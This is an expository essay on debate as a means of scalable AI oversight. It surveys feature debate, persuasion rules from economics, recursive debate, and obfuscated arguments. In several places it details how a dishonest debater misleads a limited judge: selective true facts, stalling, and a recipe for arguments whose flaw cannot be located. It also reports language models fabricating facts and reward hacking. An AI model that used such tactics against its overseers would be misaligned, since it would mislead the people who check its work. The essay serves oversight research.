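The first three columns of figures weight each fact by its importance to the sender. Three of the four models that lied distorted uncheckable facts more than checkable ones. Kimi was the strongest sender here, but when there were 24 facts, receivers caught its fabrications more often and Grok overtook it.

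As receivers, the models were almost equally accurate but incurred different penalties for checking claims. The score is roughly accuracy minus these penalties. GPT-4.1 mini matched GPT-5 mini's accuracy, but its checking penalties were large enough to make its score negative. Much stronger models have appeared since, and they may lie or check differently, but any judge with a limited budget still has to decide which claims to check. Some of this can be taught. When Mahmud and colleagues told Grok how often the most successful receivers had checked each kind of claim, its checking penalties with 24 facts fell by 18.7% and its score rose by 6.5%.

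In a debate, the debaters themselves make part of this choice, because they decide which passages to quote.

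## How much evidence the judge can take in

In the damages case, one set of documents proved the whole loss, and the judge could read all of them. A person judging a debate about a million lines of code will read perhaps a few dozen of them. With that limit, no advocate can prove everything, so the outcome depends on which facts each side picks and what the judge concludes from them.

### Four or six pixels

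The 2018 digit experiment limited how much evidence its judge could take in. Irving and colleagues trained the judge, a small neural network, to recognise digits from four or six randomly chosen pixels, and then left it unchanged. The debaters needed no training because each used a search program that tried 10,000 continuations before every move and scored them with the judge itself. Each debater could therefore predict how the judge would react to any set of pixels.

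| Pixels shown | Random pixels, judge picks among ten digits | Debate, judge picks among ten digits | Debate, judge compares the two declared digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The last column contains the headline results, but it overstates the gain over random pixels because choosing between two digits is easier than choosing among ten. When the judge had to choose among all ten in both cases, debate added 15 points with six pixels and 11.5 with four. That is still a clear gain, given that one debater was trying to mislead the judge.

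Most of the lies that worked were about 8s and 9s. A liar could easily pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Debaters could reveal only the bright pixels that make up the digit, and most of the bright pixels in a 5 would also fit an 8. The honest debater needed to show a dark pixel where an 8 would have a stroke, but the rules didn't allow that, and bright pixels, like the plaintiff's receipts, couldn't prove that something was missing.

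### Misleading with true facts

Kovařík and Carey generalised the pixel game into one called feature debate. The world is a long list of facts, or features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the question asks for a quantity that depends on some of them. Both debaters know every feature. Each states an answer between 0 and 1, and then they take turns revealing features until each has revealed N. A debater gains nothing by lying about a feature, because the opponent will point out the lie and the judge can check one feature. The judge knows in advance how likely each value is and updates his estimate correctly on the features he sees, but he still infers nothing from what the debaters leave out. The debater whose answer is closer to his final estimate wins.

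If the answer depends on no more than N features, the true answer wins, because either debater alone can reveal all the relevant features. With one more relevant feature, the winning answer can be as wrong as possible.

Suppose a bus is safe only if it passed all ten of its safety tests, and the judge thinks each result was as likely to be a pass as a fail. The bus passed all ten. Alice says it is safe, Bob says it isn't, and each can show the judge five documents. Alice shows five passes, and Bob shows five irrelevant documents, such as the paint invoice. The judge still doesn't know the other five results, so puts the chance that the bus is safe at 1 in 32, and Bob wins without having said anything false about the tests.

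The verdict can also depend on who speaks last, even when the advocates reveal only true facts. Suppose the council voted to buy the bus, and each of its next ten meetings had a 1% chance of reversing the latest decision. In fact all ten reversed it, so the original decision stands. After Alice shows the judge one reversal, he is 92% sure that the purchase is off. After Bob shows him another, he is 93% sure that it is on. Whoever speaks last can reveal another reversal if that helps, or something irrelevant if it doesn't.

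Kovařík and Carey suggest testing for this problem by running the debate again with the speaking order reversed. If the scores change a lot, the debate is probably far from reliable. But a small change proves little. With the ten safety tests, for example, Bob wins whether he speaks first or last.

A debater can also stall. Suppose Alice has five turns and needs three of them to prove that the bus is safe. Bob shows a recall notice for the brakes, which makes the bus look dangerous until Alice spends a turn showing the repair record. He does the same with the steering and the doors. The notices are real and the faults have all been repaired, but answering Bob leaves Alice only two turns for a case that takes three. If each repair took two documents to prove, Bob would need only two notices to keep her from finishing.

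Even when nobody stalls, a short debate favours the side with a few strong facts over the side with many weaker ones. Suppose the judge starts out 50% confident that Alice is right. Alice has four independent reports that each triple the odds in her favour, and Bob has two that each divide those odds by four. After seeing all six, the judge would be 84% confident in Alice's case. If each side can show only two, the judge ends up 36% confident in it.

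The error shrinks quickly if some features matter much more than others. In one version of the model, each statement reveals one binary digit of a feature, and each feature can move the answer at most half as far as the one before it. Kovařík and Carey prove that after each debater has taken 25 turns, the answer is off by at most 1/32 of its possible range, and after 100 turns, by at most 1/1,024. It is hard to know beforehand whether a real question has this structure.

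### Rules for a listener with little time

The judge who thought the bus unsafe ignored the fact that Bob showed no failed test in five turns, though a single one would have won him the debate. A judge with little time can use such omissions if he decides in advance how each one will affect his verdict. The economists Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein worked out the best rules of this kind for several small cases.

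In *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2006) consider a speaker who wants a listener to say yes. There are five facts, each equally likely to support the speaker or not, and the listener wants to say yes only if at least three support the speaker. The speaker can show only two. If the listener says yes whenever he sees two supporting facts, he decides wrongly in 10 of the 32 possible cases, which are those with exactly two supporting facts.

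The listener does better if he divides the facts into a group of three and a group of two, and requires two supporting facts from the same group. A speaker with three supporting facts can always meet this requirement, because at least two of them must be in the same group. A speaker with exactly two succeeds only if both are in the same group, which is true in 4 of the 10 cases. No rule does better when there is a single speaker who can present only two facts.

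A rival can reduce the errors further without using more of the listener's time. In *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001), two debaters on opposite sides argue about five such facts.

| Procedure | Facts shown | Wrong decisions in 32 cases |
|---|---|---|
| One speaker, any two supporting facts persuade | 2 | 10 |
| One speaker, two facts from the same group | 2 | 4 |
| Two debaters show one fact each at the same moment | 2 | 5 |
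| Two debaters show one fact each in turn | 2 | 3 |
| One debater names three facts, the other tries to refute one | 1 | 0 |

The first two rows give one speaker's results under a naive rule and under the best rule. The other rows give the best results for two debaters. Speaking in turn helps because the choice of reply carries information. Under one of the best rules, a debater who hears fact 1 must answer with fact 2. Facts 3, 4 and 5 don't count, although they are equally informative about the right decision. If he answers with fact 4, the listener infers that fact 2 did not support him.

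People seem to make some inferences of this kind unprompted. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students to imagine an argument over which of two television channels was better, in which the opponent had cited an expert's report on Tuesday's programmes. About 69% thought that Wednesday's report would make a better reply than Thursday's. One explanation is that skipping Wednesday looks like an admission that Wednesday's report would favour the opponent. But the exact rule in the model is much more demanding than this inference, and a judge would have to learn it.

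The rules above leave the choice of evidence to the speakers. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) let the listener check some of the evidence. In their example, a manager has time to call only one of an applicant's two former employers. The applicant's performance in each job was a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the manager wants to hire him if the two numbers add up to at least 1. If she ignores what he says, calls the first employer and hires him for a score of at least 1/2, she is wrong a quarter of the time. If she lets him choose which employer she calls, she should require a score of at least 2/3, because he will choose his better job. She is then wrong a sixth of the time, which is the lowest error rate any rule can achieve.

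Some error is unavoidable. Suppose each job went either well or badly, and she wants to hire only applicants who did well in both. Whatever an applicant who did well in both says, she either turns him away, which is a mistake, or calls about one job. If she calls, an applicant who did well only in that job can say the same thing and be hired, which is also a mistake.

She can sometimes do better by choosing at random which job to check. Suppose there are three jobs and she wants someone who did well in at least two. She asks the applicant to name two good jobs, tosses a coin to decide which to check, and hires him if the report is good. He has to name both jobs without knowing which one she will check. An applicant with only one good job is hired half the time, and her overall chance of error is 3 in 16, compared with 1 in 4 under the best rule without a coin. A later paper, *Checking Cheap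 Talk* (2025), describes equilibria with a similar pattern, in which a seller names a product's best attributes without ranking them and the buyer picks one to check.

If another applicant knows the first one's record, the employer can ask him which of the two named jobs to check instead of flipping a coin. He will point to the bad one if there is one, so she never makes a mistake and still makes only one call. The last row of the table works the same way. If fewer than three facts support the first debater, any three he names will include one his opponent can refute.

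Irving and colleagues built a website where people could try something similar. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and a judge who can't see it has to decide which it is. The debaters may say anything, but each can reveal only one pixel in the whole debate. If Alice lies about a pixel's colour, Bob can reveal that pixel and win, so if he doesn't, he concedes that she told the truth. The researchers played this only informally and found it extremely difficult to lie.

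### Halving a claim

Recursive debate lets the opponent choose what to check at every split. Suppose a budget has eight lines that add up to 1,000, and Alice says the total is 1,100. She must give a figure for each half of the lines, and the two must add up to her total. Bob picks the half he disputes, and Alice splits that half in the same way.

| Lines in dispute | Alice's figures | True figures | Bob disputes |
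|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 500 + 600 = 1,100 | 500 + 500 | Lines 5 to 8 |
| 5 to 8 | 200 + 400 = 600 | 200 + 300 | Lines 7 and 8 |
| 7 and 8 | 170 + 230 = 400 | 170 + 130 | Line 8 |

The judge looks up line 8, finds 130 instead of 230, and rules against Alice. He has checked three additions and read one line. Alice could have put the false amount in a different line, but she couldn't have avoided it, because true figures for both halves would have added up to 1,000. If she had started with the true total, she could have given true figures throughout, and Bob would have had to dispute a correct line.

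Each split halves the number of lines, so 20 splits are enough for a budget of a million. The judge sees only one path through the possible disputes, but that path can be evidence about the whole budget because Alice has to give both figures before she knows which one Bob will attack. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the prime numbers below some very large number, where the judge does some addition and subtraction and then tests whether one number is prime.

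Bob has to choose correctly every time. If he disputes lines 1 to 4 in the first round, Alice can defend 500 truthfully to the end and win with a false total.

The same approach helps with the safety tests and the recall notices. Alice can claim that the bus passed all ten tests and leave Bob to name one that it failed. Irving and colleagues also propose that a debater should lose if the opponent exposes a flaw in any one of her arguments, though they admit that judges may find this rule unnatural. Under this rule, Bob's three recall notices give Alice three chances to win, because a repair record for any one of them is enough. An argument built from many weak pieces of evidence also needs special treatment, because a weak piece isn't a flaw unless the debater overstated it. Kovařík and Carey left broader claims like Alice's out of their model, and they think that debate probably can't succeed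 without them.

### Questions in PSPACE

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory they require, gives a measure of how far this method reaches. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, which means its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. Working alone, this judge can answer the questions in a class called P. With one advocate to supply evidence, it can also answer those in the class NP, where a "yes" has a proof that the judge can check quickly. For example, a route through a hundred cities that is shorter than a given length may be hard to find, but the judge can easily check a proposed route by measuring it.

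With two debaters, debate can answer questions of the form "Is there a move for Alice such that, whatever Bob replies, she wins?" If the number of moves may also grow polynomially, debate reaches the class PSPACE, which contains every yes-or-no question that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. These include who wins under perfect play in any game with a polynomial limit on its length. Irving and colleagues proved that for every question in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge with whom optimal debaters produce the right answer.

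Halving shows why memory is the limit that matters. A computer with 100 bits of memory can be in 2¹⁰⁰ different states, or about 10³⁰. If it returned to an earlier state, it would repeat itself for ever, so any calculation that finishes takes at most about 10³⁰ steps. Alice states the result and what the memory contained halfway through. Bob says which half contains an error, and Alice then states what the memory contained at the midpoint of that half. After 100 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge carries out himself.

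But Bob can choose the right half only if he knows what the memory really contained at the midpoint. A machine that performed a billion billion steps a second would need about 20,000 years to compute this. The theorem assumes debaters with no computational limits. Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy and don't expect trained models to answer every question in PSPACE. They take the result to mean that, in principle, only the debaters' ability and training could limit what debate can do, not the judge's ability.

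For questions that would take too long to settle, one proposal is to let a debater answer that the debate is too short. To win with that answer, she has to last until the turns run out while her opponent tries to finish the argument.

### How few bits the judge needs

Even a polynomial amount of work can be far too much for a judge. If the work grows with the square of the input, a million-bit document takes a trillion steps. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) therefore count only the bits the judge inspects in the document or the debate transcript. They define a question's debate query complexity as the smallest number of these bits with which the honest side can always force the right verdict. The transcript can be as long as the debaters like, since the judge skips most of it.

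Suppose a circuit of s gates computes the answer, where each gate turns two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. If her answer is wrong, either some gate's output doesn't follow from its inputs or the final gate's output contradicts her answer. Bob names that gate. The judge reads log₂(s) bits for the gate's number and three more for its two inputs and claimed output, so he inspects at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, which is 23 bits for a circuit of 1,048,576 gates.

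The same trick works on the judge. After an ordinary debate, Alice writes out every step of the calculation the judge would have made to reach his verdict, and Bob points to a step that is wrong. The number of steps is polynomial in the length n of the input, so its logarithm grows only in proportion to log n. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the questions a judge can settle with a number of bits proportional to log n are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, a class slightly larger than PSPACE in which the judge also gets a fixed set of notes for each input length.

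For an input of a million bits, the paper's estimate is around 20 queries, however complex the problem. That is optimistic, because 20 is log n with no multiplier. The paper's own bound is 43 bits for a circuit with n² gates and 63 for one with n³ gates, both a tiny part of the input.

If the right answer depends on every bit of an n-bit document, the judge needs at least log n queries. Ten yes-or-no answers can lead him to only about a thousand different places, so most of a million-bit document would be out of his reach, and a change there couldn't affect his verdict. Choosing queries at random saves him at most about three, even if he may be wrong a third of the time. Randomizing helped the employer, but it is of little use once an informed rival chooses what to check.

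The bits in this result are also easier to judge than most evidence. Anyone can check a gate against its rule, but a debate about whether a drug is safe may end in a statement that a person misjudges. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models need as few checks as the theory predicts.

They also assume that both debaters have unlimited computing power, and they don't know whether the logarithmic bound holds without that assumption. In the circuit debate, Alice has to work out every gate, and Bob has to find a faulty one among a million. If he can tell that her answer is wrong but not which gate is faulty, he can't show the judge an error.

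## Obfuscated arguments, or knowing a claim is false without being able to show where

Human debaters ran into the problem of the faulty gate before anyone had written down the circuit version. In 2019 a team at OpenAI tested debate with people in place of AI systems, and the honest debaters kept meeting arguments that they knew were wrong but couldn't answer.

### Physics debates in 2019

In *Writeup* (2020), Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates in which two people who understood a physics puzzle argued before a judge who didn't. One debater defended the right answer honestly throughout, and the other defended a clearly worse answer. A typical puzzle asks whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most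 ten minutes. They chose such a high target because, in theory, honesty has a systematic advantage in debate, and that advantage ought to be obvious.

The early debates were free exchanges of short statements. They didn't work reliably, even with able and motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them or asked new ones. Over the next year the researchers added rules to counter each tactic. Barnes and Christiano list these rules in *Debate update* (2020).

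| Problem | Rule added |
|---|---|
| The dishonest debater dodges questions | Each side lists a few claims, and the debate moves to one disputed claim |
| True claims add up to a false impression | Debaters can dispute which answer the claims support |
| A word changes its meaning | Cross-examination of an earlier copy of the debater |
| A debater returns to the same question for ever | Choosing the next claim costs a small part of the score |
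| A debater overstates a probability | The score depends on how accurate the stated probabilities are |

The last rule is needed because a judge who just picks the better answer rewards exaggeration. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98%, and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge picks whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98 times in 100. Under a logarithmic score, he gains only 0.02 each of those 98 times and loses 5.3 each of the other two, so he does worse on average.

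None of these rules helped in a debate about how far water would squirt from two pipes. Barnes, who was playing both sides, was sure that without friction the water must squirt equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster (Bernoulli's principle), so she could also argue that one pipe had the higher pressure and would squirt farther. She was fairly certain that this second argument was wrong, but she couldn't find the mistake.

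Barnes and Christiano call an argument obfuscated when both debaters know its conclusion is false but neither knows which steps are wrong. The argument has many steps and few errors, so the honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

### Two rounds with a hidden factor

Their simplest example comes from prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that 323 is prime. It is 17 × 19, but imagine that neither debater can find those factors.

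Both can still tell that the claim is false. If 323 were prime, multiplying 322 twos together and dividing the result by 323 would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is 157, so 323 isn't prime. A computer finds this remainder in ten steps, eight squarings and two doublings, without finding a factor of 323. The Miller-Rabin test, which mathematicians use in practice, is a more reliable version of the same idea.

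Any number that isn't prime has a factor no larger than its square root, which here is just under 18. So Alice can defend her claim by saying 323 has no factor from 2 to 17. She splits that range into four intervals and says none contains a factor. Bob has to choose the interval he disputes, and Alice then splits it again.

| Round | Alice says there is no factor in | The false claim | Chance that a guessing Bob has found it |
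|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2–5, 6–9, 10–13, 14–17 | 14–17 | 1 in 4 |
| 2 | 14, 15, 16, 17 | 17 | 1 in 16 |

If Bob guesses 6–9 in the first round, he has already lost. Alice then says that 6, 7, 8 and 9 are not factors, which is true. Bob picks 7, and the judge divides 323 by 7, gets a remainder of 1, and rules for Alice. She wins 15 times in 16 with a false claim, and neither she nor Bob knows where the factor is.

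With a number as small as 323, Bob could try all sixteen candidates. But suppose the number has 617 digits and is the product of two primes of about 309 digits each. A computer can still run the test quickly, but nobody knows an efficient way to find the factors on an ordinary computer. Alice draws her boundaries so that a factor is equally likely to be in any of the four intervals. It takes about 500 rounds to reach an interval small enough to search, and by then the chance that Bob has picked the right interval every time is about 1 in 10³⁰¹. Halving the claim worked in the budget debate because Bob knew the true total of each half, but here, knowing which interval to dispute would amount to knowing how to factor the number.

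The judge can't solve this problem by believing Bob when he says that there must be a flaw somewhere, because Alice can say the same about a correct argument. Suppose Bob argues that the number isn't prime because it failed the test, and he supports the test by first proving a lemma and then showing that the lemma implies the test is reliable. Alice replies that one of these two steps is wrong, though she can't tell which. In both debates, one side makes a long argument and the other objects to it without locating a flaw. Checking individual steps is unlikely to show the judge which argument is flawed, because all of Bob's steps are correct and so are almost all of Alice's.

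Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge. Bob could explain that finding a mistake in a short proof is much easier than factoring a huge number, so Alice's failure to find a mistake counts against her, while his failure to factor the number means little. Barnes and Christiano were more worried by their physics questions. They could construct obfuscated arguments for all the ones they had been studying, and the honest arguments didn't look very different. In each of two honest arguments, less than half of the structure contained about 30 steps. At the final point of disagreement, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater. Even a judge who was 99% confident in each of 30 independent steps would be only 74% confident in the conclusion.

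### A recipe for false arguments

Alice doesn't need a problem from cryptography. Suppose she says that a bus is safe, and Bob knows that it isn't because he saw it fail to stop. Alice picks a relevant fact that neither of them knows, such as whether the garage fitted original brake pads, and makes two claims:

1. The garage fitted original pads.
2. If the garage fitted original pads, the bus is safe.

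Together these claims imply that the bus is safe, so at least one must be false. If the pads are original, the second claim is false. If they aren't, the first is false and the second is true, since an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So Bob knows that exactly one claim is false, but he has only an even chance of picking it.

Alice can then defend whichever claim he disputes by splitting it in the same way with another unknown fact. Barnes and Christiano show that each level has exactly one false statement, however long she continues. After ten levels, one of the 1,024 statements is false, and a judge who checked 20 at random would find it about 2% of the time.

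Statements built this mechanically would look odd in a real debate, so the version for ordinary language is looser. Alice chooses a subclaim that an honest debater might make, that would probably be true if her answer were right, and that would have about an even chance of being true if her answer were wrong. If she does this often enough, she either ends up defending something true or collects enough false assumptions to easily support a false conclusion.

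Random checks work when an argument can fail only through many mistakes at once. If a conclusion resting on 1,000 steps is wrong only when at least 200 of them are wrong, 20 random checks will find a bad step about 99% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument if it is short enough to search for errors or robust enough to survive a few, but they believe many important decisions rest on arguments that are neither.

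### The step that fails in the economic proof

In the economists' proof, an advocate who would prefer the right decision drops her own claim and proves the true state instead. In the prime-number debate, Bob wants the right decision and knows what it is, but he can't do this, for two reasons.

One is that he can't produce the refutation, even though it exists as a factor of about 309 digits that the judge could confirm with one division. Ben-Porath and Lipman's measurability condition even holds, since only a number that isn't prime has a factor to show. But their condition concerns the evidence available in each situation, and a factor that nobody can compute isn't available to Bob in any useful sense. Lipman's judge, who believed the plaintiff's figure unless the defendant's lawyer refuted it, would believe Alice.

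The other reason is that Milgrom and Roberts's advocates choose what to prove, whereas the recursive debate rules make Bob choose from a list that Alice wrote. His own evidence, the remainder of 157, shows that her conclusion is false but doesn't contradict any one of her four intervals, so he can't use it.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which proposes debate training as part of a case that an AI system is safe to use, describes obfuscation as a way for a dishonest debater to force a draw. In the small game between honest and lying debaters, honesty was the dominant strategy only because the honest side scored 0.78 against a liar. If a liar can always force a draw, that score falls to zero and training no longer favours honesty.

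### Letting Bob make his own case

If the rules let Bob make his own argument, he wins the prime-number debate at once. He reports the remainder of 157, the judge's computer repeats the ten steps, and Alice's intervals no longer matter. So the example depends on the debate format as well as on the difficulty of factoring.

Letting both sides speak isn't enough, though. Under the 2019 rules, each debater already wrote an argument of two to four claims and could object to the other's. The debate then moved to a single disputed claim, which the researchers, to be cautious, let the dishonest debater choose. Bob's argument helps him only if the judge's decision depends on it.

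Even then, the argument has to be short enough to check. Barnes and Christiano point out that if both sides can write out their complete arguments, a person or a model trained to imitate one can look for mistakes in every step, and there is no need for an elaborate debate. But people hoped to use debate on longer arguments. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) notes that an AI system's own calculation may be short while the version that a person could follow is far too long for the system to write out. If the number of steps had to be cubed, for example, a 10,000-step calculation would become a trillion steps long. The debaters would then have to explore the long version by recursion, and the natural ways of doing so bring back the problem of obfuscated arguments.

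If Bob's argument is also long, Alice can make the same vague objection to it that he made to hers, and the judge has to decide which of the two seems stronger. Comparing them this way might have worked for the two pipes, since the perpetual motion argument was arguably simpler and more convincing than the one from Bernoulli's principle. But Barnes and colleagues didn't want to rely on it, because they thought a judge in an unfamiliar subject would do better by assessing one very small claim than by going on an overall impression.

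Bob may also know the answer without having an argument for it. A physicist who has solved hundreds of similar problems can be justifiably 90% sure of an answer but unable to write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step. A reader of *Debate update* suggested that the honest debater could then start a debate about whether the other side's argument was obfuscated. One reply was that the honest debater's reasons for thinking so could be equally hard to defend, since they might just be a feeling that this way of approaching a physics problem usually gets messy.

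Complexity theory gives a measure of the loss. With debaters of unlimited computing power, debate could settle every question in PSPACE. Barnes and Christiano argue that if debaters can do only a polynomial amount of work, the judge can trust essentially only conclusions in the class MA. These have a proof of polynomial length that a judge can check quickly and with high confidence, using coin tosses. By definition, a single advocate can supply that proof. On this analogy, the rival who helped the naive judge so much no longer extends the range of questions the judge can settle.

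### Advocates who may have no evidence

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) considered an advocate who may have nothing to disclose. A manager may or may not have received information about his firm, and he can't prove that he has none. Investors then can't tell an uninformed manager from one withholding bad news, so the unravelling argument fails.

In the damages case, suppose the loss is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and the plaintiff has proof of it only half the time. A sceptical judge can't award zero to everyone who shows no proof, because many of them have none. His best award to this group is about 4.1. Plaintiffs who can prove a larger loss do so, and those who can prove only a smaller loss withhold their proof and receive 4.1. If plaintiffs had proof nine times out of ten, the award for showing no proof would fall to about 2.4.

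*The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion* (Shin, 1994) studies two opposed advocates who may each lack evidence. The judge should put the heavier burden of proof on the one more likely to be informed, because that advocate's silence is more revealing.

The same reasoning applies when Bob fails to find a flaw in Alice's argument. Suppose the judge at first thinks the argument is equally likely to be sound or flawed. If Bob would find a flaw 90% of the time when there was one, his failure should raise the judge's confidence that the argument is sound to 91%. If he would find a flaw 50% of the time, the judge's confidence should rise to 67%. If he would find one only 1% of the time, it should stay at about 50%.

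In Dye's and Shin's models, chance determines who has evidence, and the judge knows the odds. Computational hardness changes both. Alice chooses the argument, so she influences how likely Bob is to find the flaw, and she can push that chance close to zero even if she doesn't know where the flaw is. The judge has to estimate the chance without understanding the subject. Barnes and Christiano's definition therefore also requires that the honest debater be unable to convince the judge that the other side would have found a flaw if there were one. When the honest debater can convince the judge of this, as in the prime-number case, the judge can apply Shin's rule and the obfuscation fails.

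Another difference is that Dye's uninformed manager has no news to hide, whereas Bob knows that Alice is wrong. A court might help a defendant without documents by giving him more time or letting him search the plaintiff's files. Neither would help Bob much, because Alice doesn't have the factor either.

### Debaters of unequal strength

Self-play keeps the debaters equally strong, but obfuscation works even between equals. If Alice is the stronger debater, she can also steer the debate away from a flaw whose location she knows.

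Making Bob the stronger debater helps when a flaw is difficult to find, but does little when it is hidden in an enormous space. In the prime-number debate, if Bob could search 1,000 times as many candidates, he would need about 495 rounds of guessing instead of 500.

Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, measured how well weaker models can check stronger ones in four games, including a debate, and rated ability on the Elo scale used in chess. When the overseer was rated 400 points lower, it succeeded about 52% of the time in the debate game and much less often in the other three. A chess player rated 400 points lower can expect to score about 9%, so debate seems to reduce the effect of a gap in ability. Still, an overseer that succeeds about half the time isn't much of a safeguard. The win rates also don't show whether the stronger side won through an obfuscated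 argument, a plain lie or better writing.

### Obfuscation between language models

There is little evidence that language models use obfuscated arguments against each other. The July 2026 version of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* calls obfuscation a likely result of training in some settings, on the grounds that it arose naturally in earlier experiments, which were the debates between people that Barnes and Christiano described. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats obfuscation as a problem identified in theory and describes ways of avoiding it as an area of active research.

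Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, came closest to a direct test. They trained two copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a very small language model, under rules designed to resist obfuscation. The models debated multiple-choice questions about passages of several thousand words, and larger models took the place of the human who checks the final claim. The training failed, and the models settled into strategies that exploited their opponent's weaknesses or into play that carried no information.

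Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between what the rules reward in equilibrium and what gradient-based training can learn, not merely to scale. Their experiment can't really establish that. Before any training, their model sometimes failed to give a valid probability, and the scoring treated some of these failures as perfect predictions. Results from a model that struggles with the format are weak evidence about what a capable one would do. The task was also poorly suited to studying obfuscation, because a false claim about a passage usually conflicts with some sentence in it, which a competent opponent could find.

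Other recent results are more encouraging but inconclusive. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), researchers trained models on mathematics problems with a language model as the judge. When they trained a single model on the judge's rewards, those rewards kept rising while the model's accuracy peaked early and then fell. Training with debate could reduce this effect, which is evidence that an opponent can expose mistakes the judge would otherwise reward. But it doesn't show what happens when the opponent knows there is a mistake and can't find it.

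Obfuscation is easy to miss in an experiment because it looks like an ordinary loss by the honest side. To detect it, a researcher would have to ask the losing model separately whether the winner's conclusion was true, and then which step was wrong. If obfuscation was the cause, the model would nearly always get the first answer right but do no better than chance on the second. The experiment would need arguments long enough to hide a mistake, debate questions whose answers the researcher already knew, and models strong enough to know those answers too. Human debaters may be a poor guide to how often the problem will arise. In the discussion of *Debate update*, one reply raised the possibility that machine-learning models could use obfuscation even if people aren't naturally very good at it.

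## Debate rules that put the burden of proof on the claimant

An obfuscated argument wins because the rules make Bob find the flaw. Shin's judge put the heavier burden of proof on the advocate more likely to have evidence. Three newer debate protocols put the burden on Alice, who makes the claim and chooses how to support it. One makes her write out her whole argument. The other two let her leave most of the argument unwritten, as long as a few errors in it wouldn't overturn the conclusion.

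### Writing out the whole argument

The strictest rule comes from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, which appeared at a machine-learning conference in 2024. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn. Her instructions are to find the existing studies, drop those with clear flaws, keep the randomised trials that lasted at least six weeks, and combine their results. The debate then has three steps:

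1. Alice carries out the instructions and writes down every step, with the evidence for it.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, reading only the earlier steps it relies on. If it is wrong, Bob wins. Otherwise Alice wins.

As in the circuit debate, a wrong answer requires at least one wrong step, which Bob can find by carrying out the instructions himself and comparing his steps with Alice's. For an argument of T steps, an honest debater's work on either side grows only slightly faster than T, and the number of human judgements doesn't depend on T. The paper proves that the honest side always wins, even if the liar has unlimited computing power. Alice can't obfuscate because there are no unwritten steps in which to hide the mistake.

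This protocol comes closer than the others to the economists' guarantee. Alice has to supply a complete proof, and Bob saves the judge from reading it.

People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so the paper adds a version for uncertain judgements. If Alice drops a study because of a clear flaw, she must give the probability that a person would agree it has one, such as 75%. If Bob objects, the judge puts the question to human raters many times, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%. If he doesn't object, the debaters draw the outcome at random with that probability and move on. Each debater supplies a random number and they use the sum, so neither can rig the draw.

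Small errors in these probabilities can add up over a long argument. The theorem therefore assumes that if the probability of each judgement changes by at most δ, the probability of the final answer changes by less than Kδ. The honest side then wins at least 60% of the time, and the number of human judgements grows with K², not with the length of the argument. But even with K = 1, the constants in the proof require about 20 million answers to the disputed question, though a tighter proof might need far fewer.

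The main drawback is how much Alice has to write. To defend a large program, she would have to explain how and why every part works, including parts that Bob would never have questioned. She may propose her own plan instead of following the researcher's, but then she has to justify it in the same detail. The protocol doesn't help when the full argument for an answer is too long to write.

### Estimating instead of pointing

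*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* returns to recursive debate, but Bob now gives a probability for every subclaim instead of having to find the false one, and Alice has to say where his probabilities are wrong. The paper first appeared in June 2025, and its July 2026 version corrected an error in the main theorem.

The rules use a number ρ, which limits how delicate Alice's argument may be. With d rounds of splitting, numbered from d down to 1, the corrected protocol works as follows:

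1. Alice says whether the main claim is true, and Bob gives a probability p that it is. A random draw then comes out "true" with probability p. If it matches Alice's answer, she receives 1/ρᵈ⁺¹.
2. In round k, Alice says whether Bob's p for the current claim is too low (c = 1), about right (c = 0) or too high (c = −1). She then lists q subclaims and the rule that combines their answers.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. A random draw turns them into a set of answers, and the rule turns those answers into a result m, which is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false".
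4. Alice receives c(m − p)/ρᵏ.
5. Alice chooses a subclaim for the next round, and Bob's probability for it becomes the new p.
6. After round 1, Alice says whether Bob's last p is too low, about right or too high, and the judge decides the remaining subclaim. Alice receives c(m − p), where m is now the judge's answer.

The game is zero-sum.

Suppose Alice says that a statistical method is sound because most of 99 published papers support it. She is right, and 66 of them do. Take ρ = 4 and a single round of splitting, in which each subclaim is that a particular paper supports the method. The table shows Alice's average reward for three strategies Bob might use.

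| Bob's estimates | Start | Round 1 | Judge's check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method sound, every paper right | 1/16 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Method unsound, every paper right | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Method unsound, 17 of the 66 papers (chosen at random) don't support it | 0 | 0 | 17/66 | 0.26 |

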